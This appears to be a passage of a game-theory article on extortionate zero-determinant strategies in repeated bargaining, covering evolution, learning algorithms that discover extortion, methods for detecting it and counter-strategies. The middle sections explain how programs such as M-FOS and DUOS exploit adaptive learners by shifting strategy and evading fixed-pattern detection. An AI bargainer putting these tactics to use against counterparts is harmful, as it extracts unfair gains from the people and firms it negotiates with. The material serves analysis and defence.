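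Generous ZD strategies do not always beat their main rival, win-stay lose-shift. Win-stay lose-shift is not robust in Stewart and Plotkin's sense, and they found a specific strategy that selection favours to replace it. Generous ZD strategies did especially well against win-stay lose-shift when mutations were fairly common. But strategies near win-stay lose-shift were also very successful in the simulations, and which strategies did best depended on the population size, the mutation rate and the strategies available.

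Robustness does not make cooperation permanent. In a population of generous players, a player that always cooperates earns 3, the same as the others, so unconditional cooperation can spread by drift. Once it reaches about 36% of a population whose other members use the 2012 winner's strategy, a player that always defects earns more than the rest and can invade. Hilbe and colleagues describe the resulting cycle, in which selfish strategies give way to extortion, extortion to generosity, generosity to unconditional cooperation, and unconditional cooperation to selfishness again. Larger populations spend more of the cycle cooperating.

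An automated bargainer that always cooperates may therefore harm others as well as itself. It has no trouble with honest partners, but each additional bargainer like it makes the market more profitable for exploiters.

### Trained strategies in an evolving population

Most of these models consider only memory-one strategies, but the results from the 204-strategy tournament make it possible to include more complicated ones. In an earlier version of the tournament paper, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) let each strategy's share of a large population grow or shrink according to how its payoff compared with the average. They left out strategies that used knowledge of when the game would end. Only 39 strategies finished with more than 1% of the population, and all had ranked high on points in the tournament.

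The survivors mostly played very differently from an extortioner but came close to extortion against a few opponents. The 2024 version of the paper concludes that being able to adapt to the opponent is important for evolutionary success. Part of this pattern may come from training, though, because the tournament and the population included the same high-scoring strategies. No new strategies could arise in the model, so we also cannot use it to determine whether a strategy that exploits the survivors would eventually evolve.

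### Two populations that change at different speeds

In a single population, extortioners undermine themselves as they spread, because they meet each other more often. This problem disappears if the two sides of every bargain come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortionate sellers bargain only with buyers, however common they become.

But once buyers always cooperate, sellers face the temptation described earlier. A seller that extorts with a factor of three can raise its score from 3.73 to 5 by always defecting. If both populations change at similar speeds, sellers switch to defecting, buyers stop cooperating, and the extortioners' gains disappear.

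Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the microbes that live inside them. Each host played with its own group of microbes, and both reproduced according to their payoffs. When both evolved at about the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they did better at first because they could adjust quickly to their hosts. But in the long run, the hosts evolved to extort them and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation.

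Biologists call this advantage of slow evolution the Red King effect. It arises because fast-changing microbes evolve the best reply to the hosts before the hosts change again. With payoffs like those of the sellers above, a host that always defects soon faces microbes that always defect and earns 1, while an extortionate host soon faces cooperative microbes and earns 3.73. Selection among hosts then favours extortion, since the extra gain from defecting is too brief to matter.

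Something similar could happen between firms. If a large seller updates its bargaining program once a year and its customers' programs adjust every day, the seller is in the host's position. The customers' fast adaptation, which looks like an advantage in any single negotiation, would then help the seller keep the larger share.

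## Learning algorithms as victims and authors of extortion

An automated bargainer may learn by adjusting its strategy after each match to earn more in the next. If it considers only its own score and treats the other side's strategy as given, it is the adapting player in Press and Dyson's theory, and an extortioner with a fixed strategy can lead it to cooperate fully for the smaller share. Since 2017, researchers have also built learning programs that act as the extortioner, and some of these learned to extort without being programmed to.

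### One update of a self-interested learner

Many learning programs improve by gradient ascent. They estimate how their score would change if they altered each of their settings slightly, then move every setting a little in the direction that raises the score. Suppose Bob has just one setting, the probability q that he cooperates in any round, and Alice uses the strategy with an extortion factor of three, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Each of his updates is

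new q = old q + step size × slope,

where the slope is the rate at which Bob's average score rises with q while Alice's strategy stays the same.

Bob's average score is 1 − q + 7q(4 − q)/(13 − 2q). At q = 1/2 he scores 1.52 and the slope is 0.92. With a step size of 0.1, q rises to 0.59, which raises Bob's score to 1.60 and Alice's from 2.56 to 2.81. The slope stays positive up to q = 1 and the calculation does not include Alice's share, so Bob keeps increasing q. At q = 1 he scores 1.91 and Alice scores 3.73.

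The slope is positive only because Alice rewards cooperation. Against a partner that tosses a coin every round, Bob averages 3 − 1.5q, so each update makes him cooperate less. Untrained programs start with roughly random strategies, which on average respond little to the other side's moves. Two programs that learn this way therefore usually end up defecting. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call such programs naive learners. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round in a game with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, almost exactly the payoff from mutual defection.

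### Shaping what the other side learns

Foerster and colleagues proposed an alternative called LOLA, short for "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness". A LOLA program chooses its update by predicting how its opponent will change after one naive update. To do this, it adds a second term to the usual slope, which combines how much the program would gain from a change in the opponent's settings with how far its own strategy can influence that change. In the example above, Alice gains when Bob cooperates more, so the extra term pushes her towards strategies that give Bob a positive slope. Choosing one's play for its effect on what the other player learns is called opponent shaping.

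*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that two LOLA programs averaged −1.06 and mostly arrived at tit-for-tat, which surprised the researchers. Against a naive learner, LOLA averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54. Both scored higher than two naive learners playing each other, but LOLA gained more. Basic LOLA requires the opponent's exact settings and accounts for only one update ahead.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a program that plans across 100 of its opponent's updates without a model of how the opponent learns. In simple games, it reads both players' strategies after each match and chooses its own for the next. Training rewards it only for its total score. The table shows its results with the payoffs from the LOLA experiments, where mutual cooperation is worth −1 and mutual defection −2.

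| Opponent | M-FOS | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Naive learner with a trained starting strategy | −0.67 | −1.86 |
| Another M-FOS program | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS came closest to Press and Dyson's extortion when its opponent could see its next strategy and always played a near-perfect reply. M-FOS averaged −0.71, and its strategy produced a nearly linear relation between the two players' scores that favoured M-FOS. Lu and colleagues believe it was the first learning algorithm to discover ZD extortion.

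The naive learner averaged −2.14, which is worse than the payoff from mutual defection. With these payoffs, a fixed extortioner never pushes its opponent's long-run score below that level. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating often enough, then switched back and forth between an extortionate strategy and plain defection. Because the learner adjusted only gradually, it was always responding to a strategy that M-FOS was about to abandon. The argument for giving in to extortion assumes that Alice will not change her strategy, but M-FOS profited by changing its strategy.

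These are the better results from two training methods. With the other method, the naive learner averaged −1.69, and M-FOS and LOLA scored almost the same against each other (−1.03 and −1.02). M-FOS could also read its opponent's strategy directly, an advantage a real bargainer would rarely have.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a newer learning rule, DUOS, that works without this information, using only its own payoffs and the moves it observes. In 50 matches of 20 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS averaged 3.96 against a naive learner's 0.90. By the end, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

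When Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS using its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had obtained cooperation by changing its strategy from match to match, so a defence that looks for one fixed extortionate strategy could miss it.

### How extortioners can learn to cooperate

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) explains why programs that extort naive learners can end up cooperating with each other. Its experiments used the LOLA game with 2 added to every payoff, so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Programs trained to shape naive learners developed strategies that closely fitted the formula for ZD extortion, while random strategies did not. When two of these programs then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate.

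A program that trains against both naive learners and other extortioners has two incentives to change its play. Against naive learners, it earns more by rewarding cooperation, so it moves from constant defection towards extortion. Other extortioners yield more slowly but also reward cooperation, so the program earns more by cooperating with them. In mixed groups, the two incentives together led to stable cooperation. Groups made up only of shaping programs stayed in mutual defection because no program could observe how a partner learns in response to its play.

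The same reasoning explains LOLA's successes and failures. When a LOLA program looks only a few updates ahead, the opponent it predicts is still close to the real one, which is itself an extortioner, so cooperating raises the program's payoff. When it looks 20 updates ahead, the predicted opponent has had time to yield to extortion, and only the incentive to extort remains. Two such programs got low payoffs against each other, although one of them could still extort a new naive learner.

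Lu and colleagues found a more extreme case in the game of Chicken, where each player can swerve or drive straight, and both lose 100 if neither swerves. Two LOLA programs averaged −85.96, so they crashed in about 86% of rounds, because each kept driving straight to make the other swerve.

### Learning within a single game

Meulemans and colleagues had to divide their programs into fast naive learners and slow shapers. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team at Google, removed this division. It used sequence models, networks that choose the next move from the whole record of the game so far. Language models are also sequence models, but the ones used here were tiny, with a working memory of 128 numbers.

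The programs played games of 100 rounds with the same payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each program played half of its training games against another learning program and half against memory-one players with randomly drawn probabilities. It had to infer which kind of opponent it faced from the opponent's moves. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was a standard form of trial-and-error learning. In the other, the program predicted how the game would continue, simulated the next 15 rounds and favoured the moves with better simulated results. With both methods, the learning programs came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs.

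Two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection instead:

- **No varied opponents.** The programs trained only against another learning program.
- **Known opponents.** At the start of each game, the program received the memory-one player's exact probabilities, or a signal that it was facing another learner.

In both cases the programs did not need to work out their opponent's type during the game. Weis and colleagues conclude that this skill, a form of in-context learning, is essential to the result. They then reproduced the process one stage at a time.

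First, they trained a program only against the random memory-one players. It learned to identify each opponent during the game and move towards the best reply without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Next, they froze this program and trained a new one against it. The new program learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting its readiness to adapt to get more cooperation than it gave back. With the prediction method, the extortioner earned about 0.9 a round, slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. With the standard method it earned about 1.25, but its play was so irregular that Weis and colleagues suspect a complicated trick rather than steady extortion. They judged extortion by the unequal rewards instead of fitting the strategies to the ZD formula as Meulemans and colleagues had done.

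Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each got the other to cooperate more as a game went on, and training made the change last, so both became cooperative. This worked reliably with the prediction method. With the standard method, the programs at first became more cooperative, but some pairs later went back to defecting.

### Why being open to extortion can help

The adaptability that exposes a learning program to extortion can also produce cooperation. Because the program adapts to how others treat it, even a selfish partner that intends to keep the larger share can gain by rewarding its cooperation. A partner that never responds gives others no reason to cooperate with it. Unlike a player that always defects, an extortioner offers some reward for cooperating.

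Two extortioners can each score higher by becoming more cooperative. Suppose both play (7/8, 7/16, 3/8, 0), the strategy from the opening example with an extortion factor of two, under the usual payoffs. They soon reach mutual defection and average 1 each. If Alice starts cooperating one time in ten after mutual defection, her score rises to 1.36 and Bob's to 1.73, so Bob gets two thirds of the combined gain. If Bob then makes the same change, both average 1.83. A learner that looks only at its own score would therefore make this concession, whether or not the other side had already made it.

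Neither program needs to value fairness for this to happen, but both must keep learning. In the experiment with the frozen program, only the extortioner could change its weights. The frozen program could adapt during a game, which made it exploitable, but it could not learn across games that adapting this way reduced its share.

A company that trains a bargainer among varied partners and then freezes it for deployment would create a similar imbalance. The bargainer would still adapt within each negotiation, but a counterpart could keep training against it over thousands of negotiations. The extortioners in earlier sections benefited from changing slowly because their fixed policy was to hold out for more, whereas a frozen program whose fixed policy is to adapt has in effect committed itself to giving in. However, Weis and colleagues froze a program that had trained only against memory-one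 players, so one trained against the full mixture might be harder to extort.

Lee and colleagues' tournament suggests that extortioners that have not trained together do poorly against each other. Four entrants had learned to exploit naive learners and could no longer change their methods, although they could still respond to an opponent. In all six pairings among these four, both sides averaged between 1.04 and 1.42 a round, not far above mutual defection. DUOS, which had trained partly against copies of itself, averaged 2.93 with those copies but only 1.61 to 1.93 with the other four.

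Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues had found in mixed groups. Without the original code, they had to reconstruct the method themselves. The agents learned to exploit naive learners, as expected, but did not learn to cooperate in the mixed group. The reconstruction may be at fault, but for now the evidence that mixed training turns extortion into cooperation comes mainly from one group of researchers.

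### Learners with a performance guarantee

Instead of relying on the training mixture, a designer could choose a no-regret learner, an algorithm mathematically guaranteed to have a long-run average score at least as high as the best single action would have earned against the same sequence of opponent's moves. This guarantee offers less protection than it seems to, because it ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different play.

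In the prisoner's dilemma this rules out cooperation. If Bob's actions are simply to cooperate or defect, each round of mutual cooperation gives him a regret of 2, since defecting would have earned 5 instead of 3. Each round in which he alone cooperates gives him a regret of 1. His average regret compared with always defecting is therefore

2 × share of CC + 1 × share of CD.

This shrinks to zero only if Bob almost stops cooperating, which protects him from extortion only in the way that always defecting would.

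Bob can avoid this by treating whole strategies for a match as his actions, but then an opponent can lead him. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can get by announcing a strategy to which the other side gives its best reply. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies "mean-based" learners, which favour whichever action has the best total record so far. Many popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based. An opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value by steering such a learner in some games where the learner has three actions, but never when it has only two.

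Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg showed that a seller can take almost all the gains from trade with a mean-based buyer, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) recounts. But facing several learners at once can weaken the leader's position. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader gets less than the Stackelberg value.

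A stricter guarantee, no swap regret, limits the leader to the Stackelberg value. The learner must do as well as if, for each action, it had replaced every use of that action with the best alternative. This prevents an opponent from gaining extra by steering the learner from one strategy to another. But it does not prevent extortion, because an extortioner who sticks to one strategy is such a leader. With the usual payoffs and whole strategies as actions, the Stackelberg value is about 4.33, which leaves the learner with barely more than 1.

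### Learning that also weighs fairness

A learner can also pursue something other than its own score. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. At each step, each learner considers a small random change to its memory-one strategy. The selfish learner accepts the change if it raises its own score. The fairness-minded learner checks either whether the change raises the pair's total score or whether it narrows the gap between their scores, and accepts the change if it does. The more unequal the current scores are, the more likely it is to check the gap.

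In a donation game with the same payoffs that Weis and colleagues used, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating. When one learner was fairness-minded, most pairs did. If a pair starts from mutual defection, the two scores are equal, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the total by cooperating occasionally. If the selfish learner takes advantage, a gap opens between the scores, and under the fairness test the fairness-minded learner favours changes that close it. It tends to arrive at a strategy that makes cooperation the selfish learner's best reply, shaping its partner much as an extortioner would, but towards an even split.

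Both tests are necessary. A learner that considered only the total cooperated unconditionally, so the selfish partner exploited it. A learner that considered only the gap reached equal but low scores.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, with the more successful rule spreading through a population. If selection acted after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won, because the fairness-minded learner's early concessions had not yet benefited it. After about 60 steps, fairness-minded learning took over even when few learners used it at first. A firm that judged its bargainer on early results might therefore discard the rule that would have earned it more later. Selfish learning could also survive in some other games, mainly those in which two selfish learners reach a high total, even if they divide it very unequally.

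To see whether people learn selfishly, McAvoy and colleagues reexamined the 2013 experiment with German students, who grew more cooperative with the generous programs but showed no clear trend with the extortionate ones. They simulated learners facing the strong generous program and the strong extortionate one. A selfish learner came to cooperate with both, whereas a fairness-minded learner, like the students, did not cooperate fully with the extortionate program. This is good evidence against purely selfish learning but weaker evidence for the fairness-minded rule, since simply copying the partner's last move accounts for much of the same difference.

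The evolving population contained only these two rules, so fairness-minded learning was not tested against a program like M-FOS that exploits learners. Fairness-minded learning also requires comparing both sides' payoffs, so a bargainer that can see its counterpart's moves but not the counterpart's profits would have to estimate how unequal the deal is.

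## Recognising extortion from the record of play

A bargainer that wants to resist extortioners without punishing honest partners has to tell them apart, usually from their moves alone. If Bob knew Alice's four probabilities of cooperating, he could check whether they fit the formula for an extortionate strategy. But he can only estimate them from her moves, and the estimates almost never fit exactly. Knight and colleagues therefore measured how close such estimates come to fitting, and found that the leaders of the 204-strategy tournament extorted only some opponents.

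### From a list of moves to an extortion factor

Bob starts by counting. For each of the four outcomes, he works out how often Alice cooperated in the next round. Subtracting 1 from the first two frequencies gives p̃ = (p1 − 1, p2 − 1, p3, p4), the vector from the proof that Alice can tie the scores together. (In their 2019 preprint, Knight and colleagues misprinted the first two entries as 1 − p1 and 1 − p2.)

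If Alice is an extortioner and the payoffs are the usual ones, then

p̃ = α(2, −1, 4, 0) + β(2, 4, −1, 0).

The two vectors are Alice's and Bob's payoffs minus P, and the extortion factor is χ = −β/α. With estimated frequencies, there is usually no α and β that satisfy all four equations. The method of least squares picks the pair that makes the sum of the squared differences as small as possible:

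α = (10p̃1 − p̃2 + 16p̃3)/85

β = (10p̃1 + 16p̃2 − p̃3)/85

remaining error = (3p̃1 − 2p̃2 − 2p̃3)²/17 + p4².

For example, Extort-2, the extortioner from the 2012 tournament, plays (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0). Its p̃ is (−1/9, −1/2, 1/3, 0), which gives α = 1/18, β = −1/9, χ = 2 and zero error. The table applies the same formulas to the exact probabilities of some other strategies.

| Strategy | Remaining error | Implied χ |
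|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0.06 | −2.89 |
| Generous ZD, 2012 winner | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Toss a coin | 0.38 | 3.86 |
| Always cooperate | 1.24 | 0.06 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1.24 | 16 |

Bob should suspect extortion only if the fit error is small and the implied χ is above 1. Win-stay lose-shift has a huge implied χ, but the fit is too poor for that value to mean anything. Always defecting fits well but has a negative χ.

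The method works very well with long records. Knight and colleagues measured factors of 1.998, 3.002 and 4.000 for extortioners whose true factors were 2, 3 and 4. To check the method, they reran the 2012 tournament, playing each 2,000-turn match 60 times.

### How twenty rounds can mislead

Knight and colleagues also print a 20-round game between Extort-2 and a player that alternates between cooperating and defecting. If Alice plays Extort-2, she cooperates after both rounds of mutual cooperation, after one of the five rounds in which Bob exploits her, after three of the eight in which she exploits him, and after none of the four rounds of mutual defection that are followed by another round. Bob therefore estimates her probabilities of cooperating after these four outcomes as (1, 1/5, 3/8, 0).

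This does not satisfy the exact condition for extortion, p1 = (2(p2 + p3) + 1)/3, which would require p1 to be 0.72. Alice even appears never to start a conflict. Least squares does much better, with an implied χ of 1.94 and an error of 0.04.

That is partly luck, though. After both players cooperated in round 13, Alice cooperated again in round 14, but she had a one in nine chance of defecting. If she had defected and all the other moves had stayed the same, the estimate would have been (1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 0), with an implied χ of 9.9. The error would have been slightly lower, at 0.03, so a small error does not mean that the implied χ is reliable. The method gives two observations after mutual cooperation as much weight as eight after exploitation.

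Knight and colleagues found that about ten turns were enough to see that their tournament's winner was not playing a ZD strategy against either of two opponents. They expect some other players to take far longer to identify.

### An honest partner who makes mistakes

Au and Nau's *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* defines the noise level as the probability that a player makes the opposite of its intended move. Suppose Bob always cooperates and thinks Alice is equally likely to be the extortioner with χ = 3, who plays (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), or an honest partner with a noise level of 5%.

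After mutual cooperation, the extortioner defects 15.4% of the time and the honest partner 5%. Each defection therefore multiplies the odds of extortion by 15.4/5 = 3.08, and each cooperation multiplies them by 84.6/95 = 0.89. If Alice is extorting Bob, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by an average of

0.154 × ln 3.08 + 0.846 × ln 0.89 = 0.075

per round. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of 3.0, so Bob needs about 40 such rounds on average. In 40 rounds, the extortioner defects about six times and the honest partner about twice. It takes longer to clear an honest partner, about 56 rounds for odds of 20 to 1 the other way.

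Bob can make two kinds of mistake, and with a fixed number of observations he can reduce one only by increasing the other.

| Bob suspects extortion after | Honest partner wrongly suspected | Extortioner missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more defections in 40 | 32% | 4% |
| 4 or more in 40 | 14% | 12% |
| 5 or more in 40 | 5% | 24% |
| 10 or more in 100 | 3% | 4% |

Bob can lose more by wrongly suspecting an honest partner than by missing an extortioner. He averages 2.85 a round with the honest partner, but if he defects for good, she stops cooperating too, and his average falls to about 1.2. If he misses an extortioner, he loses at most 1.09 a round, the difference between 1.91 and an even split, and only if she would have yielded to pressure.

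Bob should be even slower to accuse if extortioners are rare. If only one partner in 20 is an extortioner, the odds start at 1 to 19, and evidence favouring extortion by 20 to 1 only makes them about even. To reach odds of 20 to 1, he needs about 80 rounds instead of 40.

Bob can do much better by also watching what Alice does after exploiting him. An honest partner who defected by mistake goes back to cooperating 95% of the time, but an extortioner does so only 27% of the time. A second defection in a row therefore multiplies the odds of extortion by nearly 15. With these rounds included, if Alice is an extortioner, the odds that she is one reach 20 to 1 after about a dozen rounds on average.

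However, this test can give the wrong result for a player who uses win-stay lose-shift. After mistakenly defecting against someone who always cooperates, such a player also keeps defecting, because the mistake raised their score. Bob could stop this by defecting himself, but he would then be influencing the play instead of only observing it.

### Hiding behind rare but long defections

Alice can choose how often she starts to defect by setting φ. With an extortion factor of three, she defects after mutual cooperation with probability 4φ and returns to cooperation after exploiting Bob with probability 7φ. Lowering φ reduces both probabilities in the same proportion. If Bob always cooperates, she still exploits him in 4/11 of the rounds over a long game, and the average scores per round remain 3.73 for Alice and 1.91 for Bob.

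| φ | Chance of defecting after mutual cooperation | Average run of defections | Average time from one run's start to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/13 | 31% | 1.9 rounds | 5 rounds |
| 1/26 | 15% | 3.7 rounds | 10 rounds |
| 1/80 | 5% | 11 rounds | 31 rounds |
| 1/800 | 0.5% | 114 rounds | 314 rounds |

The value of φ matters a great deal for detecting extortion, although Press and Dyson called it irrelevant to these best scores and warned only that extreme values make endless "duels" more likely. At φ = 1/80, Alice defects after mutual cooperation exactly as often as the honest partner in the example, so Bob could not tell them apart even after watching a million such rounds. He can instead look at how long her defections last, because a second defection in a row now multiplies the odds of extortion by 18.

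With a φ of 1/800, she can hide for longer. If a 100-round game opens with mutual cooperation, there is a 61% chance that she never defects. If she does defect, Bob sees a single long breakdown in cooperation, which could also mean that an honest partner's circumstances have changed. He would have to see several breakdowns and recoveries to recognise a pattern.

Hiding extortion with a very small φ makes it less effective in a short game. Over 100 rounds, Alice exploits Bob only 17% of the time on average, compared with 36% in the long run. A very small φ is therefore most useful to an extortioner who expects the relationship to last.

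### Move frequencies or the ratio of gains

Bob could ignore Alice's probabilities and simply compare how much each of them has gained above P. If he always cooperates and she defects in a share f of the rounds, the ratio of her gain to his is

(2 + 2f)/(2 − 3f).

The extortioner's share of 4/11 gives a ratio of 3, while the honest partner's share of 1/20 gives 1.14. Alice cannot lower her ratio in the long run by changing φ, because the ratio depends on how much she defects in total, not on how she spreads her defections out. A smaller φ only delays the evidence. With φ = 1/800, Bob needs about 3,900 rounds to estimate f as precisely as he could in 100 rounds with φ = 1/26.

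The ratio is also steadier than the least-squares estimate in a short record. In the 20-round game, Alice gained 31 points above P and Bob gained 16, a ratio of 1.94, which happens to equal the least-squares estimate. In the altered version, where Alice defects in round 14, the ratio rises to 2.67 and the estimate rises to 9.9.

But Bob cannot decide how to respond from the ratio alone. If he always cooperates, a partner that tosses a coin every round gains six times as much as he does, but it is not extorting him, and he would earn more by defecting. If both players defect most of the time, both gains are close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. A cautious bargainer could use the ratio as a warning, then use the frequencies to find out whether the partner rewards cooperation.

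### What Bob cannot learn without varying his play

If Bob always cooperates, he learns only p1 and p3, because he never sees how Alice responds to a defection. (Knight and colleagues list the missing probabilities as p3 and p4, but they are p2 and p4.)

Suppose Bob always cooperates with a partner who plays (11/13, 11/13, 7/26, 7/26). The partner's moves look exactly like those of the extortioner with χ = 3, and Bob averages 1.91 points a round. But this partner ignores what Bob does, so Bob would average 3.55 if he always defected. By never testing the partner, he gives up 1.64 points a round.

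When an outcome never occurs, Knight and colleagues fill in the missing probability of cooperating after it with the player's overall rate of cooperation. This can hide an extortioner. If Alice extorts a full cooperator with χ = 3, the filled-in record has an error of 0.41, almost all of it from the substituted value of p4. When tit-for-tat's opponent never defects, the same rule makes tit-for-tat look like a player that always cooperates. This helps explain its average error of 0.77 in the tournament, although its true probabilities fit the formula exactly with χ = 1.

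Errors can supply some of the missing evidence, but slowly. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kim, Choi and Baek, 2021) considers a newcomer who watches pairs of players before joining them. Everyone in the population uses the same memory-one strategy, with rare mistakes. It is one of the 16 whose cooperation probabilities are all 0 or 1. If the pairs nearly always cooperate, they could be using win-stay lose-shift, always cooperate or (1, 1, 1, 0). Telling which takes far more observations than one divided by the error rate, so far more than 100 if players err 1% of the time. The difference matters because the best reply to a player that always cooperates is to always defect, while win-stay lose-shift is its own best reply if cooperation costs less than half the benefit it gives.

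Uncertainty about the other players' strategies can also help cooperation. A newcomer who sees almost nothing but defection cannot tell whether the others always defect or use (1, 0, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), both of which cooperate after some outcomes. If all three strategies seem equally likely and cooperation costs less than 16/33 of its benefit, Kim and colleagues find that the newcomer's best choice is win-stay lose-shift, so defection is no longer self-sustaining.

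Bob could keep a probability distribution over Alice's possible strategies, instead of filling gaps with a single number, and update it by Bayes' rule after every move. Where he has no evidence, his uncertainty stays unchanged. *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023) describes a player that does this, and *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) extends the idea to games in which the state of a resource changes. In both models, the Bayesian player assumes that its opponent reacts only to the Bayesian player's last move. This would be a handicap against Alice, who also takes her own last move into account. If two Bayesian players meet, neither has a fixed strategy for the other to discover.

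### What a deliberate test costs

Bob can fill the gaps by defecting on purpose. His gain or loss depends on the partner. Against tit-for-tat with no errors, he earns 5 instead of 3 when he defects, then 0 instead of 3 if he cooperates while the partner retaliates, for a total loss of one point. After mutual cooperation with the χ = 3 extortioner, he loses about half a point on average from a single defection. Against the partner that ignores him, he gains 1.85 points. He would lose about two points in every later round against a partner that never forgives.

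Learning how an opponent behaves can be worth these losses. *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997) found that exploration could significantly improve the results of a program that models its opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (Farias and Megiddo, 2004) shows that a program must balance exploring and exploiting more carefully when its environment responds to its actions.

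Tests also make honest players harder to recognise, because the other side cannot tell a test from a mistake or an attempt at exploitation. Suppose an honest partner with a 5% noise level also tests Bob in 5% of rounds. She then defects after mutual cooperation almost 10% of the time. If Bob looks only at rounds after mutual cooperation, he needs about 190 of them instead of 40 to reach odds of 20 to 1 against her being an extortioner. Extortioners would therefore be harder to detect in a market full of bargainers that test each other.

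### Trained classifiers

A designer can also train a program to recognise strategies from examples. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, did this with FAIRGAME, a framework for running games between language models. They generated artificial games in which players always cooperated, always defected, or used tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift, some without errors and some with a 5% error rate. They then trained several kinds of classifier to identify a player's strategy from a record of play.

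Two simpler methods, logistic regression and random forests, were more than 90% accurate on games without errors, but both did worse with 5% errors. A long short-term memory network, which processes the moves in order and carries information forward, did best on the noisy games, at about 94% accuracy. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to its ability to tolerate an occasional odd move when the rest of the sequence fits a strategy.

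This accuracy is little evidence that the classifier can detect extortion, because none of the four strategies is extortionate. The classifier must divide its probability among those four, so it could mislabel an extortioner with high confidence. When Huynh and colleagues applied it to language models, they analysed only the records in which one strategy had a probability above 0.9, and set the rest aside as possible signs of other behaviour. That filter would exclude an unfamiliar strategy only if the classifier gave none of the four a probability above 0.9. Adding extortioners to the training games would help, but they would have to cover a wide range of values for both χ and φ.

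The games with language models lasted only ten rounds. If both players cooperate throughout, three of the four strategies produce the same record. Huynh and colleagues used additional rules to assign every label that fitted. An extortioner can produce that record too. If the χ = 3 extortioner cooperates in the first round against a player who always cooperates, she has a 22% chance of never defecting in ten rounds.

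## Strategies that make extortion unprofitable and still cooperate

Even if Bob knew for certain that Alice was extorting him, he would still have to decide how to respond. A strategy that resists extortion without giving up cooperation has to meet three demands:

1. It cooperates fully with honest partners and recovers when either side makes a mistake.
2. It leaves an extortioner with less than she would earn from an even split.
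3. It limits Bob's own losses, even against a partner that never changes.

### Making the extortioner adapt

Press and Dyson's argument for giving in assumes that Alice's strategy is fixed and that Bob adapts. Chen and Fu reversed the roles. They looked for fixed strategies with which Bob could lead an adapting extortioner to lower her demand, and called them unbending. A memory-one strategy is unbending if it meets two conditions against every extortioner:

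- Neither player's score depends on φ, the number that controls how readily the extortioner changes her move.
- The extortioner's score falls whenever she raises her extortion factor χ.

If φ affected Alice's score, she might be able to recover part of her loss by adjusting it. When both conditions hold, she can raise her score only by lowering χ towards 1, where the split is even.

A generous strategy enforces a fixed relation between the two players' scores, whatever the opponent does. If Bob plays (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11), the generous strategy with a factor of three, his shortfall from 3 is always three times Alice's. If Alice extorts with factor χ, her gain over 1 is always χ times his. Only one pair of scores satisfies both relations. Bob's gain over 1 is 4/(3χ − 1), and Alice's is χ times that.

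| Alice's χ | Alice's score | Bob's score | Alice's score if Bob gave in | Bob's score if he gave in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2.71 | 2.14 | 3.31 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.80 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Alice earns more by demanding more if Bob gives in, but she earns less if he plays the generous strategy. Against that strategy, her extra defections set off more retaliation, and their combined payoff shrinks faster than her share of it grows.

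Bob's generous strategy works even if he does not recognise Alice as an extortioner, because he plays the same way with everyone. No opponent can average more than 3 points per round against it. This limit also holds for programs like M-FOS, which profit by steering a learner, because Bob does not learn.

### The price of refusing

While Alice extorts Bob with a factor of three, he earns 1.50 a round with the generous strategy, 0.41 less than the 1.91 he would earn by giving in. That is less than half the 0.91 he would lose by always defecting. Once Alice offers an even split, he earns 1.09 a round more than he would have by giving in. He comes out ahead overall if she does so before about 73% of their rounds are over. If she will either turn fair immediately or never, he comes out ahead on average when the chance that she turns fair is above 27%.

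Compared with an even split, Alice loses 0.50 a round while she holds out and gains 0.73 a round once Bob gives in. She therefore does better to hold out if she expects him to give in before about 59% of their rounds are over. An unbending strategy works for Bob only if Alice believes he will stick to it, or if she adjusts her demand by trial and error while he keeps his strategy fixed. Chen and Fu acknowledge that players may give up resisting too quickly.

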